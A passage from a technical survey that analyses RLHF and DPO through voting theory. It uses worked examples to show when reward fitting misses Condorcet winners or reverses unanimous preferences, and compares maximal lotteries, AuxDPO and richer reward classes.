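The corresponding profile for p₃ has different voters but the same majority directions, and so do the profiles for p₁ and p₄. The rule must therefore return the same ranking for all of them, and any ranking is wrong for at least one profile. Majority directions don't distinguish a three-to-two majority from a unanimous preference.

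### A rule that passes both tests

The two tests are compatible, even for linear rewards. Ge and colleagues prove this with a rule called Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which uses the direction of each majority preference and a list of all unanimous preferences.

The rule gives each response a Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority. It gives first place to the highest-scoring response that some θ can rank first while respecting every unanimous preference. It then keeps that choice fixed and fills second place the same way, and so on down the ranking. Checking whether a suitable θ exists is a linear program, which can be solved efficiently. Ranking m responses takes at most on the order of m² of these checks.

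The rule satisfies Pareto optimality by construction. To see that it also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, suppose some θ produces the majority ranking. The top response then has a Copeland score of m − 1, the next one m − 2, and so on down to zero. The majority ranking respects every unanimous preference, so the rule never has to skip a response and returns this ranking. On the four-response example it returns a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c, which θ = (1, 1) produces. The rule always ranks a majority winner first, because a voter who ranks it first has a suitable θ.

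This guarantee depends on each voter's ranking coming from some θ. Otherwise, there may be no θ that respects all unanimous preferences, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then cannot fill even the first place in its ranking. Unlike linear Kemeny, the rule can also produce the same ranking for two groups of voters but a different one when their votes are pooled.

RLHF has a further problem, because the rule determines only the order of the responses. Any θ that produces this order satisfies the rule, even one a hundred times longer, but the sizes of the reward gaps affect how far the next training stage moves the policy from the reference model. A developer would have to set the scale of the rewards in some other way.

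## When RLHF misses a Condorcet winner

Rewards affect users only through the trained language model's responses. RLHF sets the probability of each response by multiplying its probability under the reference model by exp(r/τ) and rescaling, where r is the response's reward and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. With a small τ, the response with the highest reward gets nearly all the probability, even if its lead is slight.

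### From the highest reward to the usual answer

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study RLHF as τ goes to zero, on the grounds that developers usually keep τ small. In this limit, if a single response has the highest reward, the policy always gives it. With tabular rewards and complete comparisons, this is the response with the highest Borda count.

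Their example has five labellers and three responses. Two labellers rank y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ y₃ and three rank y₃ ≻ y₁ ≻ y₂. These are the same rankings as in the five-voter colour example of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, with red as y₁, green as y₂ and blue as y₃.

Red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, which gave the fitted rewards of 1.55, 1.24 and 0. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner as well as the majority's first choice. Red has the higher reward because all five voters prefer it to green, which also gives it the better average rank, 1.6 against 1.8 for blue. If the reference model gives the three colours equal probability, the trained policy answers as follows:

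| τ | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 34% | 30% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

How small τ has to be depends on the reference model. Red becomes more likely than blue only if its lead in reward, about 0.31, exceeds τ · ln(π_ref(blue)/π_ref(red)). If the reference model produces blue 25 times as often as red, τ must be below about 0.095. A response that the reference model never produces keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

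A strong penalty therefore sometimes makes the policy favour the majority's choice, but only when the reference model already favoured it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider this a new concern. The penalty leaves the policy somewhere between a pretrained model, which was trained to predict text, and a model that always gives the response with the highest win rate, and neither is guaranteed to follow the majority.

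Whether blue ranks first also depends on which responses the developer compares. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the fitted rewards rank responses by a Borda count that weights each opponent by how common it is. Red then ranks above blue only if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses, as it does when all responses are equally common. But the policy trained with τ = 1 produces green only 11% of the time, so if the developer collected a second round of comparisons from that policy and refitted the rewards, blue would come first.

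### When the preferences really follow Bradley–Terry

Liu and colleagues also prove that if the win shares follow a Bradley–Terry model exactly and no pair is tied, a Condorcet winner exists and RLHF finds it as τ goes to zero. Under the model, a majority prefers a to b exactly when a has the higher reward, so the response with the highest reward beats all the others. With enough data, fitting the model recovers those rewards.

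The colour profile is far from meeting this condition. In a Bradley–Terry model, the odds of blue against green equal the odds of blue against red times the odds of red against green. Here the odds of blue against red are 3 to 2, and the odds of red against green are infinite because nobody prefers green to red. Their product is infinite, but blue beats green by only 3 to 2.

From this profile, Liu and colleagues conclude (Proposition 3.11) that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent, meaning it does not always select a Condorcet winner when one exists.

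### Cycles are a different problem

This failure can occur even when the majorities contain no cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, some assignment of rewards agrees with every majority if and only if there is no cycle. The colour profile has no cycle. Its majority ranking is blue ≻ red ≻ green, which rewards of 2, 1 and 0 would represent, but maximizing the likelihood selects rewards that don't match this ranking.

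A cycle and a Condorcet winner can also occur together. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which y₄ beats y₁, y₂ and y₃ with 53%, 52% and 51%. Among the other three, y₁ beats y₂ with 51%, y₂ beats y₃ with 51%, and y₃ beats y₁ with 54%. No rewards can agree with all these majorities, but the Borda counts of y₁ to y₄ are 1.44, 1.48, 1.52 and 1.56, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks y₄ first and RLHF finds the Condorcet winner. If y₃ beat y₁ with 64% instead, the same response would win each pair, but y₃'s count would rise to 1.62 and RLHF would miss y₄.

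When majority preferences cycle among the top responses, there is no Condorcet winner for RLHF to miss. In the three-voter Cycle profile, the exact fit gives all the responses equal rewards, so the policy stays at the reference model for every τ. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that actual training is noisy and would probably leave one response slightly ahead. With τ = 0.01, a chance reward lead of 0.05 makes a response about 148 times as likely as a rival that has the same probability under the reference model. The policy then settles on one answer by chance, which is a real defect even though no Condorcet winner has lost.

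Small panels may often have no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues consider a fixed number of voters, at least three, who each rank n responses independently at random. As n grows, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls like 1/√n with three voters and like 1/n with any even number, up to logarithmic factors. It goes to zero even if voters tend to rank some responses higher than others, as long as the weights behind this tendency stay within fixed bounds.

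This is compatible with their positive result, even though the random rankings come from a model whose pairwise probabilities are exactly Bradley–Terry, because the two theorems concern different groups of people. If the weights are all different, the population as a whole has a Condorcet winner, which is the response with the largest weight. But a panel of three people drawn from that population will usually have none when there are many responses. The absence of a winner in a dataset is therefore little evidence about whether the population has one, and the presence of a winner can also be misleading.

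### One labeller for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, start from a puzzle: if RLHF fails so many tests from voting theory, why does it work so well in practice? Their answer is that developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair. They make the following assumption about the responses to a prompt:

- for any two distinct responses, exactly one labeller compares them;
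- the labeller may change from pair to pair;
- the choices may form a cycle, even when they all come from one labeller.

Under this assumption, they prove that the fitted rewards satisfy pairwise majority consistency and rank a Condorcet winner first. Every pair has one label, so all pairs have equal counts and the Borda argument applies. Every win share is 0 or 1, so a response's Borda count is the number of labels it won. A Condorcet winner among m responses won m − 1 labels, and every other response won at most m − 2.

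The published proof sets the slope of the loss to zero. No finite rewards can make it zero if some response won all its labels, which is exactly when a Condorcet winner exists. The theorem still holds under either of the usual remedies for infinite rewards, which are to accept limiting rankings, as Ge and colleagues do, or to add a small penalty on squared rewards.

The theorem does not specify whose majority counts. With one label per pair, the "majority" on that pair is the one person who happened to judge it. In Dong and colleagues' summary, RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency when a single evaluator labels each comparison. A reader could easily misread that as a claim that RLHF finds the population's winner.

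The colour profile provides a test. Suppose the developer picks a random voter from the five, separately for each pair:

| Recorded labels | Probability | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats blue and green | 40% | Red |
| Blue beats red and green | 36% | Blue |
| Blue beats red, red beats green, green beats blue | 24% | Three-way tie |

The theorem holds in every row, but the population's Condorcet winner ranks first in only 36% of the datasets, and red ranks first more often. If one random voter labels all three pairs, the fit reproduces that voter's ranking, so blue wins 60% of the time and red 40%. In effect, one randomly chosen person decides the result for each prompt. This is close to a procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite, in which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses to a prompt.

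Pooling many prompts changes the result again. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with its own red, blue and green answer, one label per pair and the same division of opinion. Xiao and colleagues' assumption holds on every prompt. If each of the 3,000 responses can have its own reward, the table above describes each prompt separately. But the reward might depend only on colour, for example in a model that has learned to recognize the three kinds of answer. In that case, blue beats red and green about 600 times each, and red beats green 1,000 times. These are the original win shares, so the fit puts red first on all 1,000 prompts.

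Reward models are useful because they generalize across prompts, so the second case is more relevant. A large network that memorizes individual labels would fall somewhere between the two cases. The single label protects the majority only to the extent that the model fails to generalize, so it is a weak explanation of RLHF's practical success.

The assumption also has a drawback. A tabular fit respects unanimous preferences when every voter labels every pair, but it may not when each pair gets only one label. For example, if half the voters rank a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and the other half rank c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b, everyone prefers a to b. But if voters from the first half compare b with c and d, and voters from the second half compare a with c and d, b wins two labels and a wins only one, so the fit ranks b above a. With random labellers, this happens with probability 1/16, and a and b tie with probability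 1/4.

Xiao and colleagues state that their assumption rules out a Pareto guarantee. In their example, three labels form a cycle, and the rewards are equal even though all the available labels support each preference. They call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of the cost of labelling. They recommend that developers who collect several labels per pair fit majority labels instead.

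### Whether the Condorcet winner should win

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the colour result is clearly wrong, because the model should answer blue if most people prefer blue. They propose replacing RLHF with a voting rule called maximal lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each response, and the rule chooses one that no other lottery beats. One lottery beats another if, when a response is drawn from each, more voters on average prefer the first response than the second.

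In the colour profile, the maximal lottery puts all its probability on blue. When preferences form a cycle, it spreads the probability across the responses in the cycle. If a beats b with 55%, b beats c with 60% and c beats a with 65%, the probabilities are 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Each response breaks even against this lottery, so replacing the lottery with any single response gains nothing.

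A developer can approximate this rule with Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023. It trains a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another, instead of scoring all responses on a single reward scale. Two policies then compete to produce the response people would prefer. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties or a KL penalty, the equilibrium consists of a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and that this response is the winner. Rawat cautions that some of the work linking such methods to alignment is still in preprint.

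The difference from RLHF is the opponent. Against a random choice between the other two colours, red wins 70% of the time and blue 60%, so red does better against a fixed mixture of rivals. Against an opponent who responds by always choosing blue, red loses 60% of the time.

Majoritarians can add that the fixed mixture is arbitrary. If 80 of 100 voters rank blue first and red second, and the other 20 rank red first and blue last, then red and blue tie when the data contain three shades of green, and red wins when there are four. In RLHF, near-copies like these can enter the data because the language model tends to repeat itself.

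Red can be defended as the winner because all five voters rank it first or second, while two rank blue last. An and Du suggest that some language models may feel like a "safe average" partly because Borda scoring tends to favor such compromises, and not only because of deliberate safety tuning. Ge and colleagues, who criticize RLHF for other reasons, say Borda has strong guarantees in the classical setting but consider it impractical for RLHF.

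It is also unclear how much an electoral standard should count in RLHF. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) argues that elections and RLHF differ in ways that affect how results from voting theory apply. One difference, according to Xiao and colleagues, is that an election needs a winner, whereas a language model produces a distribution over responses and can give different answers on different occasions. If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, Xiao and colleagues would have the model give that response 60% of the time. Maximal lotteries would give it every time, which disregards the minority as much as RLHF with a weak penalty does.

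For larger sets of responses, Xiao and colleagues approximate their target by the share of voters who rank each response first. In the colour profile, those shares are 60% for blue and 40% for red. The Favourite and Compromise profiles showed that pair counts alone don't always determine these shares. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also seeks a policy that represents the population proportionally, using a method with an adjustable parameter. The method satisfies pairwise majority consistency only as the parameter goes to infinity, so proportionality requires giving up some majority consistency.

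Much of the dispute between the first two camps is about whether compromise makes people better off on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines this using a model in which each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses a over b with probability σ(s · (u(a) − u(b))), where a larger s means more reliable choices. The paper defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations.

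Two small populations with s = 30 show why a worst case is needed. In the first, three fifths of the users value blue at 1, red at 0.9 and green at 0, and the rest value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. The second is the earlier example from Siththaranjan and colleagues with every utility divided by ten.

| Population | Condorcet winner, average utility | Borda winner, average utility |
|---|---|---|
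| Colours | Blue, 0.60 | Red, 0.94 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | a, 0.60 | b, 0.28 |

Each rule does badly on one of them. Noisy choices can reduce such losses, because people with a weak preference often choose the option they like less. In the colour population with s = 5, those who slightly prefer blue to red pick blue only 62% of the time. Red then wins 62% of all comparisons with blue, so it becomes the Condorcet winner as well as the Borda winner.

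Maximal lotteries do better than Borda in the worst case. Gölz and colleagues find that, without a KL constraint, the distortion of maximal lotteries grows like s/2, while Borda's is at least about s for large s and at most of order s². No method can improve on s/2 if each user gives only one comparison. At s = 5 the exact limit is about 2.5, so even the best method can guarantee only about 39% of the achievable average utility.

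The gap between Nash learning and RLHF widens when the policy may move only a limited distance from the reference model. Nash learning keeps its guarantee for every reference model and every limit, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in s. If the developer's choices of the two responses in a pair are correlated, s no longer bounds RLHF's distortion.

This is good evidence against the claim that Borda is the safer choice for average welfare. It doesn't show that the majority's favourite is better for any particular population, and in the colour example with s = 30 it is worse. It also doesn't answer a defence of Borda based on how many people get the answer they like least. Two in five voters get their least favourite answer if blue is chosen, and none do if red is chosen.

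## Whether DPO inherits the failures

DPO trains no separate reward model, but every DPO policy defines a reward for each response, and the DPO loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to that reward. Whether this reward puts responses in the wrong order, as in the failures described so far, depends largely on which probabilities the policy can produce.

### From the best policy to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They start from the second stage of RLHF, which for a given prompt looks for the policy π that maximizes

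Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)), with both sums over all responses a.

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty, written τ in the RLHF formulas above. Define

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(a) = β · ln(π*(a)/π_ref(a)) + β · ln Z.

Substituting this into the objective gives β · ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

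The second formula expresses the reward in terms of the best policy. The term β · ln Z is the same for every response to the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on reward differences, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward,

s(a) = β · ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

and the DPO loss is

L(π) = Σ n(a,b) · ln(1 + exp(s(b) − s(a))), summed over all ordered pairs (a,b).

This is the earlier loss L(r) with s in place of r. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference, so all implicit rewards are zero at first.

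### A free probability for each response

If the policy can give every response any positive probability, DPO's implicit rewards can match any table of rewards r up to an added constant. The policy proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β) does this. Searching over policies is therefore the same as searching over tables of rewards, so the best implicit rewards are the tabular Bradley–Terry fit.

On complete comparisons, DPO then ranks responses by Borda count, so it preserves unanimous preferences but can overrule majority ones. In the 100-voter profile where 51 rank a first, b's implicit reward is 0.69 higher than a's. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the responses equal probability, the trained policy produces b about 1,000 times as often as a. When comparisons are missing, this kind of DPO can also reverse a unanimous preference, as a tabular reward model can.

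This derivation agrees with published results. Gölz and colleagues state that DPO is equivalent to RLHF when each response has its own reward and the policy is unrestricted, so their bounds on RLHF's loss of average utility also apply to DPO. Halpern and colleagues note that under the same conditions, the best RLHF policy raises the probabilities of responses relative to the reference policy in the order of their Borda counts.

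The policy can give a higher probability to a response with a lower implicit reward, because each probability is the reference probability multiplied by exp(s/β) and rescaled. In the 100-voter profile, for example, the policy would still produce a more often than b if the reference model favoured a by more than about 1,000 to 1.

The loss also doesn't determine how much probability a policy gives to responses outside the dataset. It depends on the ratios between the probabilities of compared responses, so a policy could halve all of these probabilities and give the remainder to responses outside the dataset without changing the loss. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) reports that several groups have observed DPO lowering the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response.

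### A log-linear policy

The linear counterexample needs a policy with shared parameters. The simplest is log-linear, which means that π(a) is proportional to exp(θ·x(a)), where x(a) is the response's feature vector. If the reference has the same form with parameter θ_ref, the normalizing constants cancel and

s(a) − s(b) = β(θ − θ_ref)·(x(a) − x(b)).

The vector β(θ − θ_ref) can take any value, so the DPO loss is exactly the loss of a linear reward with that vector as its parameter. Every result for linear rewards under the Bradley–Terry loss therefore applies to DPO, including the reversal of unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues proved their theorem for reward models, and the extension to DPO follows from it by a short derivation.

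In the four-response instance, the linear fit was about (0.352, 0.171). With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, θ_ref is zero and the DPO policy has θ of about (3.5, 1.7). It produces response a 97.1% of the time and b 2.9%. Responses c and c′ each get about 0.015%, and c is still 0.1% more likely than c′, as it was under RLHF.

The effects are larger in variants of the instance because dividing by β magnifies small reward gaps. When the unanimous pair is a and its near-copy a′, everyone prefers a′, but the policy produces a about 7% more often. In the version with 100 responses around each of three points, each response near the origin becomes about 11 times as likely as the single response that every voter prefers to it.

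The reference can also hide a reversal. If θ_ref is (0, 1) in the four-response instance, the implicit rewards do not change, but the policy's parameter becomes about (3.5, 2.7). The policy then produces c′ slightly more often than c, as the voters prefer, but c′ still has the lower implicit reward. Someone who used the implicit reward to score other models' responses would put c and c′ in the wrong order.

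### When the number of comparisons decides the order

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study a different failure, which can occur even if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. They show that DPO minimizes

Σ N(a,b) · KL(true share, predicted share), summed over all pairs,

where N(a,b) is the number of comparisons and the KL divergence measures how far the policy's predicted win share is from the true one. If some policy in the class matches every share, the sum is zero there and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on one pair against errors on another, and pairs with more comparisons count for more.

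Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The second response therefore beats the first in 73% of comparisons and the third in 88%, and the first beats the third in 73%. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. The reference policy is uniform.

The implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant, so the third response always ranks between the other two, or ties with them when θ = 0. No value of θ reproduces the true order, in which the third response is last. The first response ranks highest when θ is positive, and the second when θ is negative. Comparisons between the first and third responses push θ up, because the first usually wins, and the other two kinds of comparison push it down.

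The sign of θ follows from the pulls at θ = 0. If developers collect equally many comparisons for the other two pairs, θ is positive when they collect more than about 3.65 times as many for the first and third responses as for either of those pairs. The following table gives the exact optima for β = 1. The uneven dataset has ten times as many comparisons of the first and third responses as of either other pair.

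| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| DPO, uneven counts | 47% | 21% | 32% | 1.90 |
| Two-stage RLHF, either dataset | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

With uneven counts, DPO makes the best response, the second, less likely than it was before training and lowers the average reward. This response is also the Condorcet winner, and the policy class contains policies that favour it. RLHF avoids the problem because its reward model has a separate number for each response and so recovers the true rewards from either dataset. RLHF then searches for the best θ given those rewards.

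Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β because their general analysis approximates the policy near the reference. The policy in this example is log-linear, so the reversal occurs for every β. No pair in the example is unanimous, so the reversal overrules only a majority preference. When the comparisons are complete, the Condorcet winner gets the highest implicit reward. The failure in this example therefore requires both a restricted policy and uneven comparison counts.

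They propose AuxDPO, a remedy that adds a free number δ to each training response's implicit reward. During training, a penalty keeps these numbers close to values that have no first-order effect on which policy RLHF would choose. The implicit reward plus δ can then match the preferences without compromising between pairs. In the three-response example, the constraint forces the first two responses to have the same δ, so θ must account for the whole gap between them. AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5/β whatever the counts, which matches RLHF for large β. At β = 1, it gives −0.5 where exact RLHF gives about −0.99, so it corrects the direction but moves θ too little.

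Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences over chat responses, and tested them on the pairs in RewardBench 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, DPO improved ranking accuracy over the starting model by 14.3% and AuxDPO by 32.4%. For Qwen3 0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8.2% and AuxDPO raised it by 18.4%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% correctly before this training, 27.1% after it with DPO, and 39.3% after it with AuxDPO.

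AuxDPO also did significantly better when only the last transformer block or a small adapter was trained. That fits the paper's explanation, since a policy with few trainable parameters should have to compromise more. However, the experiments measure accuracy on held-out pairs and questions and don't count reversed preferences. AuxDPO also adds two free numbers for every training pair, which might help for other reasons, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

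### Where two-stage RLHF and DPO part

RLHF fits a reward function from one class and a policy from another, while DPO uses only the policy class. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the methods when one or both classes are too restricted. They assume unlimited comparisons that follow a Bradley–Terry model with one true reward, and they judge a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

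If the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the best policy, both methods find that policy. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and strictly better in some cases. If only the reward class is too small, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use the faulty reward. If both are too small, either method can do better, but they perform equally when rewards and policies correspond one to one. In the log-linear case, for example, RLHF with a linear reward finds the same policy as DPO.

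Shi and colleagues also consider online DPO, which collects new comparisons from the policy during training. It can outperform both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes are both too small in corresponding ways. But they also construct a case where only the policy class is too small and online DPO has the same shortfall as ordinary DPO, even with a carefully designed sampling method.

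Their criterion is average reward, so it does not settle which method respects unanimity. The four-response instance can be worked through for each combination of classes, with a uniform reference:

| Reward class | Policy class | Likelier after RLHF | Likelier after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | c′ | c′ |
| Linear | Free | c | c′ |
| Free | Log-linear | c, for large β | c |
| Linear | Log-linear | c | c |

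In the second row, the linear reward model ranks c above c′, so the RLHF policy favors c. But a free DPO policy's implicit reward is the tabular fit, which puts c′ ahead by 1.14, so at β = 0.1 the policy produces c′ about 90,000 times as often as c.

In the third row, RLHF fails even though its reward model ranks the pair correctly. For large β, the formula that Gopalan and colleagues derive for the RLHF policy amounts to a least-squares fit of the rewards to the features, weighted by the reference probabilities. The tabular rewards are about 0.37 for a, 0 for b and c′, and −1.14 for c. Because c and c′ have almost the same features, θ is essentially fitted to the rewards of a and b and the average reward of c and c′. The resulting θ is about (0.37, 0.20)/β, which makes c slightly more likely than c′. A policy with θ = (1, 1)/β would order the pair correctly, but it gives a lower value of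 the RLHF objective.

So in this instance DPO respects unanimity if the policy is unrestricted, while RLHF needs an unrestricted reward as well. It is hard to say which row describes a real system. Shi and colleagues mention that Ouyang and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests that the reward class is more limited than the policy class. But a parameter count doesn't show which preferences a network can represent.

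RLHF can also need fewer comparisons than DPO, even when the reward and policy classes are both large enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with d features, of which only k affect the true reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n. A reward model limited in how many features it can use has an error of order k/n, up to logarithmic factors, which can be much smaller.

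### Neural policies

No comparable theorem shows that a neural DPO policy must reverse a unanimous preference. The closest link is the approximation by Gopalan and colleagues near the reference,

s(a) ≈ β · ∇ln π_ref(a) · (θ − θ_ref),

where ∇ln π_ref(a) is the gradient of the response's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters. This gradient acts as a feature vector, and the approximation improves as β grows. If four responses had gradients arranged like the features in the four-response instance, a sufficiently large β would therefore produce the same reversal, at least among policies close to the reference. Whether real responses have such gradients is an empirical question.

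The restriction on DPO's policy class may matter little for the training data. Gopalan and colleagues call the class restricted because a network has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, but they also note that the parameters usually far outnumber the training pairs. A network might therefore be able to give the training responses almost any set of rewards, as a table can. If so, a misordered training pair would more likely come from the likelihood, missing comparisons or incomplete training than from the restriction, which would matter mainly for new responses.

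A language model also differs from a log-linear policy because it produces a response one token at a time. The probability of a response is a product of one factor per token, and each factor has a normalizing constant that depends on the preceding text. Two responses usually share only the first constant, so the others do not cancel. Even if the developer trains only the final layer, the implicit reward of a long response is not linear in the trained parameters.

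Single-token responses are an exception. In the final layer, each token has its own row of parameters, so for a single prompt DPO can set each token's implicit reward separately, and it respects unanimity on complete comparisons. An ordinary reward model with a linear head on the same frozen network has only one parameter vector for all responses, so it can reverse a unanimous preference.

That freedom can make DPO worse at ranking responses outside the dataset. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that if the training responses are single tokens and only the final layer changes, DPO learns nothing about the order of tokens that never appeared in training. Training does not change those tokens' rows in the final layer's weight matrix, so their implicit rewards stay tied. Accuracy on them is exactly 50%, because ties count as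 half correct. A linear reward head can do better because an unseen token may have a representation similar to that of a token in the dataset.

With longer responses, the result can be worse than a tie. Razin and colleagues trained models on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Explicit reward models with a linear head and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. The analysis of a single training step suggests this happens because raising the probability of a chosen token can lower the probability of other tokens that would fit the same context, including those in a response with the same meaning.

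### How often DPO misorders responses

Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average share of test pairs that each kind ranked in the same order as the labels.

| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
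| The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

DPO's implicit reward did worse than the explicit reward model on familiar kinds of prompts and better on unfamiliar ones. When trained on mathematics instead, both ranked about 97% of held-out mathematics pairs correctly.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, tests the implicit reward of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO. That reward ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an explicit reward model of similar size, reached 70.0%. The two models differ in more than reward type, so the comparison by Razin and colleagues is better evidence about the effect of DPO itself.

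A reward can match the majority preference and still make errors on these benchmarks. If 75% of people prefer a to b and the benchmark records one random person's choice, a reward that ranks a above b is marked wrong a quarter of the time. But this label noise cannot explain the implicit reward's whole error rate on UltraFeedback, because an explicit reward scored more than ten percentage points higher on the same labels.

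Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses and followed 1,000 training pairs. They measured which response in each pair the policy made more probable. When the validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap between the responses in pairs that were already in the right order.

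Much of this can happen even when the implicit rewards are correct. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response is 20 higher than for the chosen one. The policy gives the chosen response a higher probability only if that response's implicit reward lead exceeds 0.1 · 20 = 2, a predicted win share of 88%. If only 75% of voters prefer the chosen response, a perfectly fitted policy gives it a lead of just 1.10. The policy therefore still gives the rejected response a higher probability, as the reference model does, even though the implicit rewards rank the pair as most voters do.

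But the reference model does not explain everything. Chen and colleagues calculated how well perfectly optimized policies would rank pairs from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for which they knew the share of raters who preferred each response. Starting from the reference model of Zephyr-7B-DPO, such a policy would rank 99% of pairs in the majority's order at the median of the β values they tried. Zephyr-7B-DPO itself ranked only 42% in that order. Their calculation treats each pair separately and assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, so it leaves out the conflicts between pairs that cause the failures in the small profiles. Even so, a gap this large means that a trained model can behave very differently from the exact minimum of the DPO loss.

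## Richer reward models and better-spread data

When the comparisons are complete, a model that fits a separate reward to each response never reverses a unanimous preference, but a linear reward model can. A developer could make the reward model more flexible or choose the comparisons more carefully, and Hollender and Kraiczy study both options.

### How many responses a reward can fit freely

Suppose a linear reward has d features and voters compare d + 1 responses. The loss depends only on the d reward gaps between one response and each of the others. If the corresponding feature differences are linearly independent, the responses are in general position, and some θ produces each possible set of gaps. The fit then gives the same reward gaps as a table with a separate reward for each response, so it respects every unanimous preference when the comparisons are complete.

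Each additional response adds a gap to fit but no new parameter. In a plane, the limit is three responses, and the earlier example with c and its near-copy c′ shows that four can produce a reversal.

When a dataset has several prompts, only the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt matter. A prompt with five responses has four independent gaps, and a prompt with two has one. A final layer with 4,096 features can fit arbitrary values for at most 4,096 independent gaps, and preference datasets often contain many more.

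Nasipuri and colleagues write that a linear reward cannot produce most rankings of more than d + 1 responses. This is slightly too strong when the number of responses is just above d + 1. For four responses in general position in a plane (d = 2), a linear reward can produce up to 12 of the 24 possible rankings, or half. For ten responses, it can produce at most 90 of 3,628,800.

They also propose a reward between linear and tabular, which adds a separate correction, or slack, to each response's linear reward. If three responses have the values 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear reward can never rank the middle one first. Adding a slack of 1.001 to the middle response, with θ = 1, puts it first. Their method finds the smallest total slack that lets the rewards pass both tests by a chosen margin. But a new response has no slack, so the developer must score it with the linear part alone,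 which may fail the tests. They therefore offer a second version that also penalizes the linear part's errors.

### Polynomial rewards

A polynomial reward can use features and their squares and products. With two features, a polynomial of degree k has (k + 1)(k + 2)/2 coefficients, so it can assign any rewards to that many responses in general position. That is 3 responses for degree one, 6 for degree two and 10 for degree three.

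Hollender and Kraiczy prove in Theorem 1 that for every degree k there is a profile with three voters and k(k + 1) + 2 responses on which the best polynomial fails both tests. This holds for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable and rising at zero, including the Bradley–Terry loss.

Two of the voters have the parameter (1, 0) and the third has (0, 1). The features can be read as helpfulness and harmlessness, so that two voters care only about helpfulness and the third cares only about harmlessness. Response c is at (0, 0) and c′ is at (δ, δ) for a small positive δ, so c′ is better on both features and all three voters prefer it. On every other pair, the more helpful response scores lower on harmlessness, so the voters split two to one.

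The construction starts by placing c′ at the same point as c and calculating the best free rewards for this case. For quadratics, where there are eight responses, c and c′ share a reward of 0 and the other six get about 0.27, 0.44, 0.62, 0.79, 0.97 and 1.16.

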